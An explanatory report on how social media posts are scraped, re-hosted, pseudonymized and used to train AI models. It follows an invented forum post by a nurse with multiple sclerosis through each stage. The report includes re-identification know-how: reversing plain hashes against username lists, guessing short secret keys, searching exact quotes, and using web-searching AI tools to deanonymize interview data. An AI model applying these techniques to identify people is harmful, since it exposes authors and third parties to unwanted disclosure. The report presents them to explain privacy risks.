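# Consent, pseudonymization and provenance in social media data scraped for AI training

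## What a scraped social media corpus is and whose interests it touches

A scraped social media corpus is a collection of posts that software has copied from forums and social networks. Social scientists use such collections to study how people talk, and AI developers use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from enormous numbers of examples. The people who wrote the posts usually have no dealings with whoever copies them. They were writing for other members of a forum, often under an invented name, and many never find out that their posts were copied.

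A corpus is a body of text gathered for research or for training a model. Scraping is the automated copying of content from websites, feeds or search results. A scraper may copy a single forum or follow every link it finds. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national privacy regulators, issued draft guidance on scraping and on anonymization; the law firm Hunton gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) divides the work into four steps: choosing what to collect and what to leave out, transferring the pages to storage, removing duplicates and page code, and arranging the rest in a usable format. Someone often then re-hosts the copy, which means publishing it somewhere other than the platform where people wrote the posts.

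Pseudonymization means replacing direct identifiers such as usernames, so that nobody can tie a record to a person without additional information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires whoever holds that information to keep it separate and protect it (European Data Protection Board [EDPB], 2025). Anonymization is a much stronger condition, under which the people in the data are no longer identifiable by means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The risk of identification need not be zero, only "insignificant in reality" (EDPB, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, 2026).

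Researchers sometimes confuse pseudonymization with anonymization. For *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), an experiment that compared AI-written discussions with real ones from Reddit, the team replaced usernames and profile pictures with fictional ones and described the data as anonymized. Reddit has many thousands of topic forums, called subreddits, where members vote posts and comments up or down. Most of it is public, so anyone who searches the web for a distinctive sentence may find the original, including the username.

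Re-identification means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person, or to another account of the same person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) uses the word more narrowly, for data that had been presumed anonymous. A provenance record documents where data came from, when and under what terms they were collected, and what was done to them afterwards.

### One post, six stages

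Suppose that in March 2021 a nurse joins a public forum for people with multiple sclerosis under the name marshlight. She names her town, which has about 9,000 people, and writes that she is 34 and works nights on the dialysis unit of its only hospital. A neurologist diagnosed her six weeks ago, and her brother has the same disease. Her ward manager doesn't know about the diagnosis yet and has already complained about her sick days. She asks how other people cope with fatigue on night shifts. Within a week the post has 212 votes and 40 replies, including a long one from a pharmacist about when to take medication.

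1. Publication. The forum shows the post to anyone who visits. Its database also holds the time, the score and everything else marshlight has written there.

2. Collection. A scraper copies the thread, and a good deal comes along with the words. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison of Reddit with the AI-agent network Moltbook, lists the fields in an archived Reddit post. They include a link back to the original page, the forum's name, the score, and the author's "flair", a small label that a member wears in one forum. In a medical forum, that label could be a diagnosis.

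3. Re-hosting. The scraper publishes the collection, and from then on the forum has no control over the copies. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new AI models, took its posts from a bulk file on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data, and not from Reddit itself. Copies can multiply fast. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, report 2.2 million downloads for one family of web-scraped image-and-caption datasets.

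4. Removal of the username. Someone replaces marshlight with user_48213. This may happen before re-hosting, after it, or never. Marshlight was already a pseudonym, so the swap hides a nickname. The town, the unit, the age, the diagnosis and the brother all stay in the text.

5. Training. A developer runs the text through a model, which adjusts its internal numbers to predict it. The model does not store the post as a file, but it may memorize parts of it, which means retaining training text in a form that it can reproduce. Hong and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers extracted such text from ChatGPT, personal details included.

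6. A request for deletion. In 2026 the nurse is applying for a new job. She deletes the post and asks for the copies to go too. The forum can remove its own page. The bulk file, the downloads and the model are in other hands, the dataset now lists her under a code she has never seen, and, as the EDPB notes, nobody can easily delete personal data from a model after training.

### Why developers want forum text

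A forum thread is structured roughly like an exchange with a chatbot, and its votes are attractive for training because thousands of strangers have already rated the replies for free. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) took about 80,000 Reddit posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities, treated each post as a user's request and each comment as a possible reply, and trained a small model to predict which replies the community would reward. A comment counted as rewarded if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment above it. The small model then graded the output of larger models during further training.

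The marks may not measure accuracy or helpfulness. The larger models in that experiment became slightly better at recognizing humor, but their factual accuracy fell in every condition, even when they received only the grades and never saw Reddit text directly. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) similarly used votes on more than 310,000 post-and-comment pairs from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, to train a model that helps volunteers word their replies. They warn that upvotes may reflect what feels good to bystanders more than what helps the person in distress.

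Specialists such as pharmacists answer questions on forums in plain language, and developers can turn those answers into study material. For its open model Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI selected subreddits of academic interest and had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), these questions supplied 5.9% of the 100 billion tokens (word fragments) in midtraining, a later and more selective phase of training. In a small trial, a mix of half forum questions and half web pages beat web pages alone by 3 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from the forums. The multiple-choice format probably accounts for a good part of it, because questions built from ordinary web pages helped almost as much. On multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics, they added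 1.9 points and the Reddit questions added a little over 2, though the baselines may have differed.

Reddit posts were also easy to get. Until 2023, people could search and download them through a service called Pushshift, according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025). Scott and Roberts were still using Pushshift's archive three years later.

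Social media posts are also attractive as data because they include personal detail. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a comparison of human and AI advice, relies on Reddit partly because posters give enough context for strangers to help. The nurse mentions her night shifts, her unit and her diagnosis because a useful answer depends on them, but someone could also use these details to find her.

### The parties and what they want

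- The author wants answers from people who know the illness, and she wants her manager not to read the question. The EDPB counts control over one's own data among the interests at stake, and adds a "chilling effect": people who expect mass collection may censor themselves. In the nurse's case, that would mean not asking.

- The people in the post want much the same privacy, with less say in the matter. The brother never joined the forum, and his diagnosis is in the corpus anyway. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person who uploads data from the person the data are about, since the latter may neither know of the upload nor have agreed to it.

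- The platform wants members to keep writing and outsiders not to take the results for nothing, all the more since Reddit and others began to sell access to AI companies.

- The scraper wants wide coverage at low cost. It may be a volunteer archivist, a university team or a contractor. If it works to a developer's instructions, the developer will generally be the controller, which is the GDPR's word for the party that decides why and how to process personal data. If it built the dataset on its own account, the EDPB holds each of them responsible for its own part.

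- The dataset host wants to distribute useful files without having to vet every record in them.

- The model developer wants text that improves the model, and as few legal claims as possible. It doesn't always want the identifying parts. Scott and Roberts removed author, subreddit and time in one version of their data, on the theory that a model would lean on them as shortcuts. That version predicted votes less well and trained better models. Privacy was not the motive, but here the developer and the nurse happened to want the same deletion.

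- The regulator wants somebody to be answerable for each step, and wants useful research to continue.

One organization can fill several of these roles, but when they are split among organizations, a person with a complaint may be sent from one to another. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion image links with captions. When asked to take the records down, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset held only links. The dataset did hold only links, but this left the patient to track down every website that had a copy.

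### Three questions that people run together

A scraped social media corpus raises three questions: whether the author of each post agreed to its use, whether someone can identify her, and whether anyone can show where the text came from. A developer who says that its data are "public", "anonymized" or "documented" has addressed at most one of these questions, and sometimes none.

The nurse chose to post on an open page, but the EDPB states explicitly that putting personal data online does not amount to consent to scraping for a particular purpose. Removing her username does not supply that consent either. The same gap appears in the crisis-forum study. Kim and colleagues gave informed consent materials to the paid raters who judged their model's replies, and told them they could stop at any time. The people who had written the posts were protected by the removal of identifying information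 and a decision not to release the raw data. Those are sensible protections against exposure, and the team's ethics board approved the study, but they are not permission from the people who wrote to the forum in a crisis.

Details that are common on their own can identify a person when combined. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Similarly, many people are nurses and many have multiple sclerosis, but a town of 9,000 with one dialysis unit may have only one 34-year-old night nurse who has the disease and whose brother has it too. Her colleagues could recognize her from these details without any software.

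Good documentation does not prevent the people in a dataset from being identified. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, so the dataset's publisher and release date are known. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 of the interviews with scientists and used off-the-shelf AI tools that search the web to link six to specific scientific works, in some cases identifying the interviewee. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extends the attempt to all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. This lower rate is only mildly reassuring, because the dataset has no identity labels to check against, so nobody can say how many matches are wrong or how many people the search missed.

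Five versions of the nurse's post, all invented, show how the answers come apart:

| What happens to the post | Did she agree? | Can someone identify her? | Can anyone show the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scraper swaps the username and keeps the link to the thread | No | Yes, very likely | Yes |
| The scraper also strips the link, the date and the forum's name | No | Probably, from the details | No |
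| A researcher publishes only a count of members who mention fatigue, with the method | No | No | Yes |
| The nurse donates the post to an archive under her real name, and the archive files her signed form | Yes, but her brother did not | Yes, by her choice | Yes |
| A third party copies the donated post without the form | Only to the archive's use | Yes | No |

Keeping a scraped post traceable can make its author easier to identify. Consider a nurse who posted on a forum as marshlight. If the dataset keeps the link to her original thread, its host can show where the post came from and find her record when she asks for deletion. But until the forum takes the page down, anyone who downloads the dataset can follow the link to her username and then to her other posts. Removing the link makes her username harder to find, but it also removes the host's easiest way of locating her record.

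## How posts are collected, cleaned and re-hosted

The way a post is collected partly determines whether the dataset keeps its username, link and time. Some methods return a structured record with all three, while others return a block of text with the username somewhere in it. The methods also differ in whether the platform finds out about the collection.

### Routes into a platform

A platform's application programming interface (API) lets other people's software request data, such as the newest posts in one forum, and receive it as structured records with labelled fields. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) lists fields for Reddit data, including the account name, the permanent link, the time of posting to the second, the score and the author's flair. The platform sees every request because its own servers answer them, and it can cap requests, charge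 for them or cut a user off. In 2020 Reddit's API returned at most 100 items at a time, which slowed large-scale collection but didn't prevent it.

In *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight*, Failla and Rossetti (2024) used the official API of Bluesky, a social network much like X. They started with the followers of Bluesky's own account, then collected those people's followers, and continued until they found no new accounts. A second pass, through the lists of accounts each person followed, brought the total to 4.1 million accounts, about 81% of the network. They then downloaded 237 million posts. Collecting the accounts and posts took about ten days in total.

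An API also makes it easy to start with posts on a topic and then collect the full histories of the people who wrote them. For *PolitiSky24* (2025), researchers monitored three political feeds on Bluesky for 16 days in November 2024 and identified the 8,561 people who had posted there at least ten times. They then downloaded everything those people had ever posted or reposted on the network, nearly 18.5 million items.

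Bluesky also has a live feed, the "firehose", that anyone can connect to for free. It transmits each public event as it occurs, such as a new post, a like, a follow or a deletion. A collector who loses the connection can retrieve events from up to 72 hours earlier, according to *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024). *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) used the firehose to collect 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025. Each post comes with its text, a creation time and the author's decentralized identifier (DID), a unique code for the account. The creation times aren't fully reliable because users and outside apps can set them, and Failla and Rossetti had to discard posts with bad dates.

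Someone who starts collecting Bluesky posts late can still get earlier ones. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) describes how to request a list of all active users and then download each user's complete records. Bluesky could close these channels, but outside developers use them to build apps and custom feeds, and this openness is much of the network's appeal.

A crawler, by contrast, fetches web pages as a browser would. Failla and Rossetti describe custom scrapers for a single platform as programs that imitate regular users. They are slow, often break the terms of use and may stop working when the site changes its code. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web and gives the copies away, works on a far bigger scale and does not target forums in particular. A crawler records the address of each page and the time of its own visit. The username and the date of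 the post are usually on the page too, but only as text among menus and buttons, and the next step may remove or keep them. A platform can spot crawlers in its server logs and block them, or ask them to stay away in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers whose traffic looks like that of many separate readers are harder to spot and block.

A scraper can also avoid the platform by searching for its pages on a search engine and saving the results, usually a title, an address and an excerpt. The requests go to the search engine, so the platform can't see or block them itself, and Reddit has gone to court over the practice. Failla and Rossetti call this route cheaper than scraping, but they cite earlier work in which popular users, positive posts and nonpolitical subjects were strongly overrepresented in the results, so a question in a small forum about a chronic illness might never appear.

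Finally, researchers share finished archives, often as torrents, which people download in pieces from one another's computers. A team at the University of Notre Dame built a corpus of 47 million Reddit posts and comments about drugs largely in this way. Its dataset page, *Request access to the OP-R1 Reddit corpus*, describes software that downloaded only 56 of the 79,895 files in a torrent. Those files supplied 36.5 million items, and the team got the rest from the API of an independent archive. Anyone who collects posts this way gets only the fields that the first collector kept. The downloads send no requests to Reddit's servers, so the company has no traffic to detect or block.

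### From a list of sources to a training file

OpenAI relied on Reddit users to select the web pages used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, explains that Common Crawl had serious quality problems and that sorting a full copy of the web by hand would have been too expensive. OpenAI instead took every outbound link on Reddit that had at least 3 karma, the site's points, as a sign that other people had found the page interesting or at least funny. This produced 45 million links. After OpenAI extracted the text from the page code, removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, and did some further cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents remained. *WebText Background*, from the open replication OpenWebText2, describes that further cleaning as "undisclosed".

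WebText is a Reddit corpus only in a loose sense, since its text comes from other sites that Reddit users linked to. A blogger who had never used Reddit could be in it because a stranger had posted a link to their blog and a few people had upvoted it.

*Dolma* (2024) explains how the Allen Institute for AI prepared Reddit's own posts for an open corpus of three trillion tokens. The team started with 378 million posts and comments from Pushshift, the archive that Baumgartner and colleagues describe. It first had to decide what counts as a document, because threads branch into replies but a model processes text in sequence. Small test models did better when each post and comment was a separate document than when the team joined them into conversations.

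The team then dropped text that wasn't in English, comments under 500 characters, posts under 400, anything over 40,000, and comments with fewer than 3 votes. It also dropped posts that their authors had deleted or marked as adult, posts that moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums. It removed every document containing text that looked like an email address, phone number or IP address (which identifies a device's internet connection), and also removed exact duplicates. About 80 billion tokens remained.

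The nurse's post from the multiple sclerosis forum would probably pass all of these tests because it is long enough, has 212 votes and contains no phone number. The pharmacist's long answer might pass too, but a reply that just wished her luck would not. The length and vote filters are meant to improve quality, but they probably also favor posts in which people explain their circumstances.

Deduplication can remove the record of where a post was originally published. The Dolma team removed 53.2% of its web documents because their URLs had already appeared, then 14.9% of the rest because they were empty or identical to another document. If three other sites have copied a forum post, only one version survives, and its URL may not be the forum's.

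The username usually disappears at a different step, when someone chooses which fields to write to the final file. The Dolma team kept the forum's name and the thread's id with each Reddit document. The table below shows the very different choices other teams have made. It includes the *Arctic Shift Reddit Archive*, a copy of Reddit's history hosted on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models.

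| Dataset | Username | Way back to the post | Time of posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues (Reddit) | Kept | Permanent link and post id | To the second, plus the time of capture |
| *Arctic Shift Reddit Archive* | Kept | Post id, plus the link for text posts | To the second, without the time of capture |
| OP-R1 Reddit corpus | A code instead | Post id | To the second |
| Failla and Rossetti (Bluesky) | A number instead, including in the text of posts | None, apart from the wording itself | To the minute |

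The OP-R1 team removed each post's permanent link because it leads directly to the thread. The team kept the post's id, which anyone can look up on Reddit, so that researchers could reconstruct conversations. It is open about this and reviews every request for access. But for text posts, the link is still in the dataset, because the column for image addresses contains the address of the thread.

Without the time of capture, nobody can tell how old a score is, or whether the author had an hour or a year to delete the post before the archive copied it.

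### Reddit's archives before and after 2023

Pushshift began collecting Reddit data in 2015. Its programs put new posts and comments in a queue and stored them in a searchable database and in monthly files that anyone could download. By April 2019 the files contained 651.8 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2.9 million forums, going back to 2005. Pushshift also ran its own API, which handled 500 million requests a month and let users search the full text of comments. By late 2019 more than 100 peer-reviewed papers had used its data, some of them on addiction, eating disorders and sexually transmitted infections. Baumgartner and colleagues asked users simply to cite Pushshift.

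In April 2023 Reddit announced new rules for its API. According to *Reddit Rehab* (2025), a study of the apps that shut down as a result, the changes took effect on 1 July and were meant to prevent other companies from training AI on Reddit's data. Developers now needed Reddit's approval to train language models on its content (Search Engine Journal, 2023). "The Reddit corpus of data is really valuable," said Steve Huffman, the chief executive (Platformer, *Reddit goes dark*). Members were more upset about losing their apps, and thousands of forums went dark that June over the new fees (Associated Press, *Reddit is grappling with a user protest*, 2023).

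Pushshift also lost its access. According to the blog post *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, one purported reason was that it kept posts after users had deleted them, required a separate opt-out request, and was slow to act on those requests. Some people used it specifically to find deleted messages. According to Nordic APIs' *Everything You Need To Know About the Reddit API Changes*, Reddit said it was working to restore access for approved moderators.

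Researchers had a harder time. Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab waited months for an answer from Reddit, until it found a personal connection there, according to Fast Company Middle East. Media Cloud announced in *Update to Tooling* (November 2023) that its search tool for researchers no longer covered Reddit or X.

The new rules could control future requests, but copies of much of Reddit already existed elsewhere. The Allen Institute downloaded most of its Pushshift files in March 2023, weeks before the announcement, and the last of them in May. Pushshift then stopped distributing the files, but according to the Dolma documentation, people could still find them through torrents and some public web archives.

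Arctic Shift has continued this work. It publishes Reddit data in bulk and offers a limited API and a tool for downloading everything by a particular user. GitPedia's *Arctic shift*, a copy of the project's page, lists a release for May 2026, published on 11 June. The project's API was still supplying new material in late July, when the OP-R1 team finished collecting data. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) still relies on older Pushshift data, though it mentions a newer edition that covers 40,000 forums.

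The Hugging Face copy is probably the easiest to use. It had 1.6 billion posts and comments on 25 March 2026, while a program was still converting the torrents, and 5.9 billion by 8 April, according to an update to open-index's *Arctic Shift Reddit Archive*. People can search it without downloading it, and one of the sample queries on its page ranks the most active authors by username. Its creators did not filter the data or remove personal information. They advertise it as containing every post and comment since 2005, but acknowledge further down the page that Pushshift missed some. In July 2026 a developer published a new version of *arctic* (2026), a software package that downloads the torrents, converts them and can upload the result to Hugging Face, so anyone with enough disk space may be able to make another copy of Reddit with little technical skill.

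### The Bluesky datasets

On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a million posts from Bluesky's firehose, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). Each post came with its author's DID. Candid.Technology's *One million Bluesky public posts released on Hugging Face* also mentions a tool for finding users by their DID. Van Strien intended the data for machine learning research, and the dataset's description prohibited using it to build bots, generate fake content or extract personal information.

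404 Media, a technology news site, reported on the dataset that evening. Hundreds of people replied angrily to van Strien, and within about 12 hours the data were gone. Van Strien apologized on Bluesky for an approach that had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection", and left the empty page up so people could keep commenting.

Some of the reaction was vicious, including death threats. The blog post *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, by an AI practitioner who also became a target, identifies two groups among the critics: artists and writers who object to AI training, and people who post adult material and may have worried about copies they couldn't delete. Together these groups made up only 10 to 20% of the critics. Most of the others had ordinary profiles, which suggests that the objection went well beyond people whose work competes with AI. The author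 also argues that nobody had scraped or stolen anything, because the firehose is open to all. That is a fair point about access, but it doesn't answer the complaint that nobody had asked permission.

The argument continued on the dataset's own page. In *Discussion about dataset removal*, tobiasdrundridge accepted that anyone could still obtain similar data but objected to being "treated like a resource". Several others thought that van Strien should have included only people who had opted in. Defenders of the dataset replied that people had chosen to publish their posts, that archives of published material are valuable, and that people who dislike an open network can join a closed one. One participant argued that if researchers stop making public datasets, companies will make private ones and take less care over them. Van Strien agreed with the critics that letting people decide whether to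 take part could have been a better approach.

The defenders were right that removing the dataset of one million posts would change little. New datasets appeared within 24 hours, some partly as a joke at the protesters' expense. One developer released two million posts, and Bluesky suspended the developer's account and then reinstated it. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* describes a set of eight million posts and then, within about a week of the protest, one of 298 million. The anonymous creator of the largest set told objectors that they shouldn't post if they didn't want anyone to record their posts. By then, at least six similar datasets were on Hugging Face.

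Failla and Rossetti's collection, which has 235 million posts after cleaning, had already been public for months. 404 Media contrasts it favorably with the newer collections because it was "anonymized" and came with instructions for requesting exclusion. "Pseudonymized" would be more accurate, since the dataset still includes the full text of the posts.

### Why the copies outlast the post

A downloaded copy of a post stays unchanged even after the author deletes the original. Bluesky's firehose announces deletions, and a program that stays connected can act on them. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a service that recommends academic papers from Bluesky posts, monitors the firehose for deletions and marks the deleted posts in its database. To do the same for a downloadable dataset, the maintainer would have to keep publishing corrections, and everyone with a copy would have to apply them.

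Pushshift's archive lacks the text of Reddit posts that were deleted before Pushshift reached them, but it may still have the originals of posts deleted afterwards. The Dolma team's filter for deleted posts presumably misses those later deletions, since it can only catch deletions that the archive had recorded.

Many posts fall into this gap. *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* reports that users delete about 20% of their own submissions in popular technology forums, 32% in forums on sensitive subjects such as depression and addiction, and 48% in popular advice forums. Almost half the posts in an early snapshot of an advice forum could therefore be ones that users later deleted. These figures come from Pushshift, and the blogger notes that they can't be extended without it.

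Taking down one copy has little effect on the others. The Reddit archives were built from one another. Pushshift's files went into torrents, Arctic Shift reprocessed them, and the Hugging Face archive and the OP-R1 corpus both draw on the result. Removing a post from one of these doesn't remove it from earlier files or from copies that people have already made. The later Bluesky datasets didn't depend on van Strien's file. The firehose was still open and anyone could collect the posts again, so deleting his file would have made no difference to them even if nobody had downloaded it.

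One surviving copy can also undo another's protections. According to the OP-R1 team, a post's id leads to the author's account only while the post is still on Reddit, so deleting the post should break the link. But the Hugging Face archive lists usernames next to the same ids. Someone with both datasets could identify the author of a deleted post about heroin if the archive copied it before it was deleted.

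## How usernames and personal details are removed, and what remains

An account name is stored in one labelled field of each record, so replacing it takes a few lines of code. Personal details in the text of a post are much harder to remove because they can appear anywhere and take any form. The table lists the usual methods, roughly from weakest to strongest, as they would apply to the nurse's post.

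| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the username field | marshlight | An empty field | Her username in other people's replies, and all of her text |
| Plain hashing | marshlight | A code that anyone can compute from the name | The name, to anyone with a list of usernames |
| Keyed hashing | marshlight and a secret key | A code that depends on both | The name, if the key leaks |
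| Random replacement table | marshlight | A random code, and a private list pairing names with codes | The name, if the list leaks |
| Pattern filter | The text | The text without anything shaped like a phone number or email address | Names, places, jobs, illnesses |
| Name-detection software | The text | The text with people and places masked | Names it fails to recognize, and descriptions such as "the only hospital" |
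| Rewriting by a language model | The text and instructions on what to hide | New wording | Clues that the instructions don't cover |

The ranking is rough. Deleting the username field leaves no code to attack, so in that respect it is safer than a plain hash. But it also makes it hard to tell which posts share an author, and researchers often need to know that. Replacing the username with a code, however good, leaves the text of the posts unchanged.

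### Why a plain hash gives little protection

A hash function turns any text into a code, and the same text always gives the same code. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody can work backwards from the code to the text, but an attacker can still guess the text, hash the guess and check whether the codes match.

A toy function shows the problem. Number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, multiply each letter of a username by its position in the name, and add up the results. For marshlight that is 13×1 + 1×2 + 18×3 and so on up to 20×10, which comes to 648. The publisher replaces "marshlight" with 648. The attacker copies the usernames from the forum's public pages, computes the code for each one, and looks for 648:

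| Username | Plain code | Code with the secret word "moss" in front of the name |
|---|---|---|
| nightowl | 532 | 1140 |
| saltmarsh | 558 | 1178 |
| marshlight | 648 | 1284 |

SHA-256 produces far longer codes, and two usernames will practically never share one, but the same attack works, and it is fast. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives 2 minutes and 16 seconds as the time an ordinary laptop needs to hash all 4.3 billion possible internet addresses in the older, still common format. At that rate, about 32 million a second, hashing a list of 100 million usernames would take just over three seconds. Such lists are easy to find because public archives of Reddit include usernames.

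In 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counseling service that had allegedly sent Facebook the hashed email addresses of its visitors and users. According to the complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook presumably had most of those addresses already and only needed to hash its own list to find the matches.

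A secret key prevents this attack. In the last column of the table, the publisher puts the word "moss" in front of each username before computing the code. An attacker who doesn't know the word gets 648 for marshlight, finds no 648 in the dataset, and can't identify that user's posts this way. Real systems use a long random key and a more careful way of combining it with the username. The key has to be long because the attacker may have an account on the forum. They can find their own post in the dataset, note its code, and try one key after another until their username produces that code, which would take almost no time with a word like "moss".

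A leaked key also ends the protection for every author at once. If the publisher shares the processing script without removing the key, anyone who finds the key can rebuild the whole column.

A random replacement table has no key to guess, because no calculation connects marshlight with user_48213. But the publisher has to store and guard a list of every username, which for a large forum means millions of entries. PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* mentions this as the drawback of lookup tables. Some publishers may prefer to number the accounts in order, which is simpler, but the numbers can reveal the order they appeared in the original data.

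Destroying the key or the list after use removes the risk of a leak. But when the nurse asks the publisher to remove marshlight's posts, it can no longer look up her code and has to search for the text of her posts instead.

### Why datasets keep one code per author

*Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of messages from Discord, a chat platform organized into communities called servers. It contains 2.05 billion messages from 4.7 million users, dated 2015 to 2024, and covers 3,167 servers, a random tenth of those in Discord's public directory. The researchers replaced each person's username with an invented one that stays the same throughout the dataset, and deleted display names. They hashed user and message IDs with SHA-256, including user IDs that appeared inside messages, and cut the hashes to 12 characters. They kept the rest of the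 message text and the timestamps.

The paper describes the hashing in some detail but mentions no secret key. If none was used, anyone who knows a person's Discord ID can hash it and find that person's messages. Shortening the codes to 12 characters hardly prevents this. If the codes are hexadecimal, as is usual, there are still about 281 trillion possible codes for fewer than 5 million users, so a false match would be rare. The paper also describes no step for removing names typed in the messages themselves, such as "thanks Karen".

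Aquino and colleagues call this anonymization, although it is really pseudonymization, and they acknowledge that no process can guarantee absolute anonymity in data with so much context. A Discord spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online* accepted that the researchers had tried to protect people's identities, but the company still objected to the scraping. Around the same time, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online*, a programmer released a tool called Searchcord that displayed chat histories from another dataset without hiding who wrote them. If two such datasets overlap, someone could match messages by their wording and find the names of the people who wrote them.

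Giving each author one consistent code keeps their posts together. A researcher who finds 400 posts about fatigue in the multiple sclerosis forum can then tell whether they come from 400 people or from ten who post constantly. The researcher can also follow a member from diagnosis through the first year of treatment, or check whether people who get kind replies come back. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* illustrates what is lost when codes change, using five messages between two computers. An analyst counts two parties if each computer keeps one code, but the same exchange appears to involve ten if the codes change with every message.

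Replacing each username with a new code in every thread is a possible compromise. If a nurse asks about night shifts and later thanks a pharmacist in the same thread, readers can see that she wrote both posts, but they can't use the code to follow her into other threads. With a new code for each post, her answer to a follow-up question would seem to come from someone else.

The link also makes a single slip more harmful. Suppose marshlight mentions a half marathon in one thread and her daughter's school play in another. Neither detail identifies her on its own, but a shared code connects both to her town and her job. Anyone who identifies her from one post can then attribute all the others to her, including the ones where she was careful. Changing the codes would reduce this danger but not eliminate it, because software may still connect the posts through her style and the facts she repeats.

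### How software cleans the text

Pattern filters search for text in a fixed format, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They are fast enough to run on billions of posts. *PAAC* (2026), which compares several filters with a language model, finds that the filters handle structured fields well but fail on personal names and on passwords and other credentials that have no fixed format. Someone also has to write a new pattern for each new kind of detail.

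Name-detection software is trained on labelled examples to find and mask words that are likely to name people, places or organizations. It can miss even a famous name that is spelled normally. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) tested four off-the-shelf systems, at their most inclusive standard settings, on 1,841 emails that mention Ken Lay, the former head of the collapsed energy company Enron. One system, Privacy Filter, left Lay's full name in 225 of the emails, or 12%.

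A language model can rewrite a sentence instead of just blacking out words. It could, for example, change "the dialysis unit of the town's only hospital" to "a hospital ward". The simplest method is to give the model the text and tell it to remove identifying details. *GRASP* (2026) describes a more elaborate method in which one model guesses details such as the writer's age, location and job, another edits the text to prevent those guesses, and the two repeat the process.

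Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 tools for removing personal details in *RAT-Bench*. They generated texts about invented people whose characteristics followed US census data, cleaned the texts with each tool, and had a language model try to recover the details. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a name or address, or enough other facts that fewer than five people in the country would probably share them. This is a better test than counting masked words, because masking every "female" in a text may do little to protect someone if the tool misses her date of birth.

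On average, the risk was 44% when details appeared in standard form and 69% when they were phrased unusually. The language models handled unusual phrasing much better than the name detectors did, but most tools of either kind failed when a text only implied a detail. Microsoft's Azure service reduced the risk most, partly because it deleted more than necessary. The guess-and-edit method worked very well when given the exact details to hide, and less well with a generic list. This matters for forum posts because nobody knows in advance which detail, such as a mention of a brother, will identify the writer. Since the texts were synthetic, the percentages are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how many real forum members someone could identify.

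Rewriting can also disguise an author's style. *I Am No One* (2026) reports that a small language model, given five samples of each author's writing, lowered the F1 score of authorship-detection software from 66 to 26. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of guesses that are right) with recall (the share of all targets found). The rewritten text was about as fluent as the original. The drop is large, but the software was still sometimes right.

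### What survives in the nurse's post

Suppose a publisher replaces the username marshlight with a random code, runs a pattern filter, and masks names and places. The post might now read: "I'm 34 and work nights on the dialysis unit of the only hospital in [PLACE]. I was diagnosed with MS six weeks ago, and my brother has it too."

Invented but plausible numbers suggest that the nurse's description very probably fits nobody else, even without the town or the detail about her brother. If the country has 300 dialysis units with ten night nurses each, there are 3,000 such nurses. If their ages are spread evenly over 40 years, about 75 of them are 34. If one in 500 has multiple sclerosis, the expected number who fit the description is 0.15.

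Even when the details in a post fit only one person, a reader needs other information to identify her. A stranger has no list of nurses with multiple sclerosis to check. Her ward manager, the person she was worried about, already knows her age, unit, shifts and sick days, and can identify her from the post alone. Masking the town therefore protects her fairly well from strangers but hardly at all from her manager.

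Her exact wording also remains in the dataset. If she wrote "I can't tell ordinary tired from MS tired any more", anyone who reads that line in the dataset can search for it online in quotation marks. If the search engine has indexed the forum, the first result may be the original thread, with marshlight's name above the post and a link to her profile. Replacing the username doesn't prevent this, whether by hash, key or table. The search fails if the sentence is too common, if the forum blocks search engines, or if she has deleted the post and no copy is online. For Reddit posts, a searchable archive can be used instead of a search engine.

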